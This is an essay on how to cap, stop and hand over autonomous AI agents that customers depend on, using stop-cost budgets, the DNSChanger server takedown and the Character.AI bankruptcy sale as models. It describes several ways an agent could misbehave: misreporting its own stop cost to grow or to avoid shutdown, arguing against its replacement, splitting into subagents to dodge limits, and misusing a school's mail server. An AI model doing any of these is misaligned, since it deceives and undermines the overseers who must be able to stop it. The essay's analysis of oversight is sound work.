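Capping an agent's growth can cost potential users a lot of money. Without a cap, the invoice agent would reach 214 shops after a year at 15% monthly growth. If it saves each shop $100 a month, a cap of 52 shops denies the other 162 a total of $16,200 a month. Stopping the larger agent in an orderly way would cost about $78,000 more than stopping the capped one. The lost savings would exceed that amount in five months.

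This is a good argument against a fixed number of customers but a weaker one against a stop budget, because the owner can always add money. Covering all 214 shops would take $102,700, which would cost about $8,200 a year at 8% interest, while the shops would together save roughly $257,000 a year. If the service is that valuable, somebody should be willing to pay for a safe exit. An agent without an owner has nobody to add money, but it should be in run-off anyway.

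### Who estimates the stop cost

An agent that calculates its own stop cost has a reason to understate it. If it reported $240 a shop instead of $480, it could take on 104 shops with a $25,000 budget, but an orderly stop would actually cost $49,920, about twice that budget. Once someone proposes to stop the agent, it has a reason to overstate the cost instead. Models already show a similar bias when they argue against their own replacement.

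One remedy is for anyone deciding whether to stop the agent to rely on the same estimate that the agent registers for its budget. Exaggerating the estimate would then use up the budget, and understating it would weaken the agent's case for staying. This wouldn't protect the shops from an honest mistake, or from an agent that prioritized growth over survival, so someone independent should still telephone a few customers and use the results of rehearsals. New agents could start from a standard figure for their type of business.

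### Splitting the business into pieces

An agent at its limit could create four subagents, or four companies, and give each 50 shops. Whether this defeats the limit depends on how regulators write it. If they require a dollar in reserve for every dollar of stop cost, splitting gains nothing, since four businesses with 50 shops each need the same total reserve as one with 200. A surcharge for customers who can't move also comes to the same total either way. But if regulators exempt small agents, or the rate rises with size, splitting becomes profitable.

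That is a reason to apply the budget from the first customer and base any surcharge on the lack of substitutes. Where rules do depend on size, regulators have to count all the agents under common control together, as they do with a bank's subsidiaries. The Delaware draft blocks chains of AICs by forbidding one from being the member of another, but it doesn't stop one ordinary company from sponsoring several.

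The hard part may be finding out who controls what. Markovic describes Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one corporation, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves the corporation's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. A payment company could still refuse to process these corporations' fees until it saw a reserve.

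### Many small agents on one model

Budgets for individual agents can be inadequate when many agents have to stop at once. Suppose 20 separate agents each serve 50 shops, and all of them run on the same AI model. Stopping any one of them in an orderly way would cost $24,000, which is within its $25,000 budget. If the developer withdraws the model with 30 days' notice, all 1,000 shops will need a new service at the same time.

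The estimate of $480 a shop was based on nine in ten shops being able to move. If other services have room for only 300 of the 1,000, the cost is (300 × $200) + (700 × $3,000) = $2.16 million, while the 20 budgets total $500,000. Each agent calculated correctly on its own, but they all counted on the same spare places. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2023 that agents built on the same model could fail together. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly withdrew two models from everyone.

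Requiring some agents to have a working fallback on a different model would cut the cost substantially. If half of the 20 could switch without interrupting their service, only 500 shops would have to look elsewhere. With room for 300 of them, the cost would fall to (300 × $200) + (200 × $3,000) = $660,000. That is still more than the budgets hold, so regulators would also need to set a limit for each model, covering all the agents that run on it. Each agent's owner would also have to pay to keep a second model ready and to check that it follows the same rules as the first, a check *HGC* recommends for any change of provider.

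## Stopping an agent on which people already depend

Limits on growth help only if somebody imposes them early. An overseer, such as the company that hosts the invoice agent, may not notice a problem until the agent serves 214 shops. Suppose the agent has been sending its invoices through a school's mail server without permission, which costs the school $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. An orderly stop would have cost the shops $19,200 in total when there were 40 of them, but would cost $102,720 now that there are 214.

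| | 40 shops | 214 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an orderly stop | $19,200 | $102,720 |
| Harm avoided over one year | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Harm avoided over five years | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Months until the harm avoided equals the cost | 9.6 | 51.4 |

An overseer who looks one year ahead would stop the small agent and keep the large one running. The decision changes at 50 shops, and an agent growing by 15% a month reaches that size in less than two months. An overseer who looks five years ahead would stop both, but nobody can be sure that an agent would last five years if left running. An overseer who decides again each year, looking only one year ahead, would never stop the large agent.

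The calculation also assumes that the harm stays the same as the agent grows, but some harms grow with it. If the agent were chasing people for bills they had already paid, each new shop might add $50 of harm a month. An orderly stop would then pay for itself in 9.6 months at any size, because the harm and the cost of stopping would both grow in proportion to the number of shops.

### A threat that nobody believes

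The overseer could announce in advance that it will stop any agent that does this much harm, however many customers it has. If the shops believe the threat, they have a reason to keep usable copies of their own records. Suppose those copies let each shop move for $100. An orderly stop would then cost $21,400, less than a year's harm, so the overseer would carry out the threat, as the shops expected. If the shops instead expect leniency, they don't keep copies, a stop would cost $102,720, and the overseer would be lenient, as they expected.

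Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where society would prefer to have no houses. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they wouldn't live there. But they know the government will protect any houses that exist, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

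Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the policymaker makes the best available decision in each period, taking earlier decisions as given and expecting to choose later ones in the same way. In their two-period model, such a policymaker ignores how the second-period policy, π₂, affects what people do in the first period, x₁. The neglected effect on social welfare, S, is:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

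The first factor is how much people's early choices respond to the policy they expect. The second factor, in brackets, is how much those choices affect welfare, both directly and through later choices, x₂. For the invoice agent, π₂ is the decision to stop it and x₁ is whether shops keep copies. A consistent policy is the best one only if one of the two factors is zero. If no shop or owner would have prepared, whatever the overseer threatened, the first factor is zero, and the overseer's only problem is that it acted too late.

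This can happen even when the overseer is diligent and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott describe a policymaker who knows the effects of each decision and considers the whole future, and remark that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently". Their remedy is to bind policymakers with rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can still allow for different circumstances if it fixes the response to each one in advance.

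The effect on other agents can also justify a stop. Stopping the large agent costs $78,720 more than it saves in the first year, but if it led the owners of four other agents to prevent the same harm, it would save another $96,000 a year. A bookkeeper with one agent has little reason to count that saving, but a hosting company or regulator that deals with hundreds of agents has reason to. Still, owners know that the overseer will be tempted to leave the next agent running too, so they are more likely to believe a threat to stop an agent when stopping it costs little.

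### Servers that criminals left behind

The main way to make stopping an agent less disruptive is to separate the service from the agent. The overseer can then stop the agent today and end the service months later, with a caretaker (a separate operator who keeps a service going for a limited time) running it in between. This gives the people who depend on the service notice before it ends, without leaving the agent running to do more harm.

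In 2011 American authorities stopped a criminal network, DNSChanger, on which its victims' computers depended. Computers find websites through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numerical address. From 2007 a group based in Estonia spread malware that made computers send these look-ups to the group's own servers. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Seven Individuals for Engineering Sophisticated Internet Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2011) describes how someone who clicked on a link to the American tax authority could end up at the website of a tax-preparation company. The group earned at least $14 million from diverted clicks and swapped advertisements. Its malware also blocked antivirus updates.

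Estonian police arrested six men on November 8, 2011, and American authorities seized the servers in New York and Chicago. IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?* reports that the original plan was to shut the servers down quickly. But the infected computers couldn't find websites without them, and prosecutors estimated that there were more than four million of these computers in over 100 countries. A federal court in Manhattan therefore appointed the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) to run clean replacement servers for 120 days.

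ISC's founder, Paul Vixie, installed the two replacements overnight, as he described on CircleID (2012). The team spent a couple of hours working out how the criminals' equipment fitted together and moving the first victims to the replacements, then a couple more moving and testing the rest. By 7 a.m. the team could switch off the old machines.

Far fewer than four million computers seem to have relied on the servers by then. Vixie told a Senate subcommittee that the network included at least 600,000 computers (*Testimony of Paul Vixie*, 2014). In January 2012 the replacement servers kept an average of 430,000 internet addresses connected, according to Route Fifty's *Feds try to buy more time for DNSChanger cleanup* (2012). An address can serve a whole office, so the number of computers was probably higher. Even so, multiplying the loss per user by four million would have greatly overstated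 the harm from a shutdown.

### Notices, an extension and the final cut-off

The authorities missed their first deadline, March 8, 2012. Vixie explains that at first the only sure cure for many victims was to reinstall Windows, and that the malware had also changed home router settings, which most people don't know how to fix. Victims had little reason to try because their internet connections worked. Google (2012) added that many warning campaigns couldn't target the affected users, and that only half of those users spoke English as their main language.

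On February 17 the government asked the court for four more months. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site, ran an informal poll in which readers opposed an extension by about nine to one. Many argued that people would clean their computers only when something stopped working, and that the same machines probably carried other malware.

Judge Denise Cote granted the extension anyway, letting ISC run the servers until July 9. Nextgov's *Court extends life support to corrupted government computers* (2012) describes her order, which also required ISC to record the addresses of computers still using the servers and report back in May, and barred the authorities from monitoring the content of the look-ups.

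Large organisations had already made progress. Early in February, a security company had found infections at half of the Fortune 500 companies, but KrebsOnSecurity reported that the number was down to 94 by February 23. Households needed more direct contact. In May, Google began warning affected users. A contributor from Comcast, an internet provider, wrote on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2012) that the company had tried email, letters, voicemail, automated calls and increasingly persistent notices in the browser. According to the industry group M3AAWG, researchers at Georgia Tech later studied the clean-up and found that telephone calls, billing notices and redirects to special web pages were among the most effective methods.

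Scientific American's *"Doomsday Virus" Fizzles Out, Thanks to Internet Providers* reports that the number of affected addresses fell from about 300,000 in mid-June to 210,851 on July 8. It dropped by about 89,000 in those roughly three weeks, compared with 130,000 in the previous five months. The approaching deadline probably helped, but some providers were also setting up their own replacement servers, and moving a customer to one of those lowered the count without cleaning the customer's computer.

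The court order expired at 12:01 a.m. on July 9, and the servers shut down. *Malware deadline passes, very few knocked offline* (Ortutay, 2012) gives the FBI's final figures as about 41,800 infected computers in the United States and 211,000 worldwide. Few people lost their connection. AT&T had promised to run replacement servers for its customers until the end of the year, Verizon offered extended support through July, and Time Warner Cable set no end date. Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012) reports that other providers sent affected users to help pages.

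Chester Wisniewski, an adviser at the security firm Sophos, thought the authorities should have turned the servers off sooner. His view has some support, since the eventual shutdown caused little disruption and the delay left infected computers open to other attacks. But the shutdown went smoothly partly because providers had used the extra months to prepare. The second deadline probably held because turning the servers off had become much less disruptive by July, when half as many addresses were affected as in January and providers were ready to help many of the remaining users.

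### Six steps in order

The DNSChanger case suggests a procedure for an agent that people already depend on.

| Step | In the DNSChanger case | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new commitments | Police arrested six suspects and froze their accounts | The payment company declines new customers |
| 2. List the dependants by contacting them directly | ISC logged addresses, and providers traced customers | An investigator telephones everyone who pays the agent |
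| 3. Install a caretaker | ISC connected two clean servers | Another bookkeeping service takes over the records and invoices |
| 4. Stop the agent | The team switched off the criminals' equipment | The host suspends the agent, and the bank revokes its access |
| 5. Give notice | Google, providers and others warned users | The caretaker sends every shop its records, a closing date and a list of alternatives |
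| 6. End the service | The servers went off on July 9, 2012 | The caretaker closes the last account |

The freeze comes first because every new customer makes the later steps harder. Formal notice comes after the stop, so the agent can't spend the notice period coaching its customers or altering their records. In 2011 the authorities had to carry out steps 3 and 4 before step 2, because they could identify victims only when infected computers began contacting the clean servers. An overseer should do the same if an agent is stealing money, since stopping the theft matters more than completing the list. But if a service keeps people alive, nobody should stop the agent until the caretaker has shown that it can run the service.

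Step 4 should suspend the agent and keep a copy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* distinguishes an off switch, which stores an AI system's weights and current state so that someone can restart it, from a kill switch, which destroys the system. The paper draws this distinction for future systems that might have a right to go on existing, but it is also useful for an agent with no rights. The caretaker may need the agent's memory to find out which late payers a shop wants to treat gently, and an overseer who suspended the agent by mistake can restart it.

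Suppose a caretaker can run the invoicing for all 214 shops for $10,000 a month. The shops' fees bring in $5,350, which leaves a shortfall of $4,650 a month, or $13,950 over three months. If the caretaker uses that time to write an export that lets every shop move for $200, the moves cost $42,800 and the total is $56,750. That is a little over half the cost of an orderly stop without a caretaker, but still more than a year's harm to the school. If a buyer takes over the service and the shops can stay, the only cost is the $13,950 shortfall, and the overseer can justify stopping the agent by counting no more than seven months of harm to the school. Money set aside in advance could cover the shortfall.

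### Selling the service

Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would stay up during the sale process but would close if no suitable bid came. Users could export their data or delete their accounts in the meantime.

The company held an auction on December 1. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million for the platform and its AI models. There is also a backup bidder in case that deal fails. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

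A sale may therefore keep the service running under a new owner, but the buyer would get the same models. In the DNSChanger case, by contrast, the caretaker replaced the criminals' servers. Earlier in the year, Character.AI settled several lawsuits from families who had accused the platform of encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. If the models are at fault, the new owner will have to correct them after the sale.

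A sale can also turn dependants' private information into an asset. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI, citing more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions states had requested to protect users' data. In the DNSChanger case, by contrast, ISC recorded only each victim's address, the time and a port number, not the names of the sites they looked up. The FBI and the Justice Department refused to receive victims' records.

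Unlike the six steps, the bankruptcy also leaves the company running its own business under the court's supervision. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) calls such a company a "debtor-in-possession". This arrangement may suit a company whose managers answer to a judge, but an AI agent in the same position would be managing its own replacement.

### Who may order the stop

When the principal is gone, the agent's host can act fastest. Its terms of service probably let it suspend an account for misuse, and it needs nobody's permission to shut down the server. But it knows little about the agent's customers and may have no right to give their records to a caretaker, so if it acts alone, it will probably stop the agent abruptly.

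A court can do more. In the DNSChanger case, one appointed the caretaker, set the closing date and limited what anyone could monitor. Vixie wrote that no private company could legally have offered the replacement service on the open internet without a judge's permission. However, a court acts only when somebody asks. Prosecutors asked in 2011 because there was a crime, but an abandoned agent may involve no crime. In the invoice example, the school could sue over its mail server, or a shop could sue to get its records.

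With the owner missing, the judge might hear only one side. In written answers to the Senate, Vixie (2014) expressed concern about the standards for orders made after hearing only one side in takedowns of criminal networks. A judge could reduce the risk by appointing a lawyer for the dependants, who may disagree with both the host and the school.

A regulator is better placed to assess the effect on other agents, and it could approve caretakers before anyone needs them. But it can order a stop only if a statute gives it the power, and Perez's incident records suggest that legal authority is often missing. The most practical arrangement is probably that the host freezes the agent, a regulator or an injured party applies to the court, and the court appoints the caretaker. The host should act alone only when waiting would do more damage than an abrupt stop.

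If the agent runs a company, the state can also dissolve the company. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* counts this power as an existing off switch. Humans, unlike companies, have rights that no state can extinguish, so according to the paper, a conflict of rights would arise only if the law someday treated an AI system as a person with rights of that kind.

That is a good answer to anyone who claims that an AI-run company has a right to exist. It is less helpful for working out how to stop the agent. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence, but the software runs until somebody with access halts it. In the bookkeeper's case, there was never a company to dissolve.

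### Caretakers who stay too long

A caretaker may also want to keep its role. If it earns monthly fees, it has the same reason as the agent to keep customers from leaving, and each time its term ends it can argue for an extension because people still rely on it. The temporary DNSChanger servers ran for eight months instead of the planned four, and some internet providers then continued the service themselves.

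ISC could not extend its own term in that case, because the government had to ask for more time and a judge had to agree. On the NANOG mailing list, Vixie told a critic who suspected a profit motive that the FBI's payments only covered ISC's costs, that ISC had no shareholders, and that it would have to shut the servers down when the order ran out. A caretaker for the invoice agent could be paid a fixed sum, with a third held back until the last shop had left. Fees would go into a separate account, so the caretaker would earn nothing by staying longer.

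Some people who depend on a service won't act until it fails. Vixie opposed permanent replacement servers, but was willing to accept a provider using them to deliberately break a few customers' connections at a time, so that those customers would call for help. Similarly, the caretaker could suspend invoicing for one day at ten shops that had ignored its letters, then telephone them. It would be reckless to interrupt dialysis supplies this way.

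### When nobody else can do the work

A caretaker may have no way to run some services without the agent. The agent may do work that no person or other program can do, or it may be the only one that understands a system it has built over several years.

A replacement often needs to do only part of what the original did. ISC had to answer look-ups but not reproduce the criminals' advertising business. The caretaker of the invoice agent could send correct invoices and record payments but drop the custom reports, which most shops could manage without for three months. If even the basic work needs AI, the caretaker could start a fresh copy of the same model with new instructions and no access to the old agent's accounts. This helps if the agent's instructions or memory caused the trouble, but not if the model itself did.

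In a few cases, an agent will have to keep running for a while. If it controls an electricity grid and the utility needs nine months to train operators to replace it, it has to run for those nine months. In the meantime, the utility can stop it from signing contracts or changing its own software, have engineers approve its riskier actions, and hand control to people one district at a time. The agent's shutdown date should depend on when the operators pass tests that someone other than the agent sets and marks.

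Companion chatbots are harder to stop, because attached users may not accept a substitute, and preserving the character would also preserve whatever was wrong with it. If the harm is serious enough, the operator has to end the service and accept that some people will grieve. The operator can still tell users in advance when the service will end, and give them a copy of their conversations and the phone number of a person to talk to.
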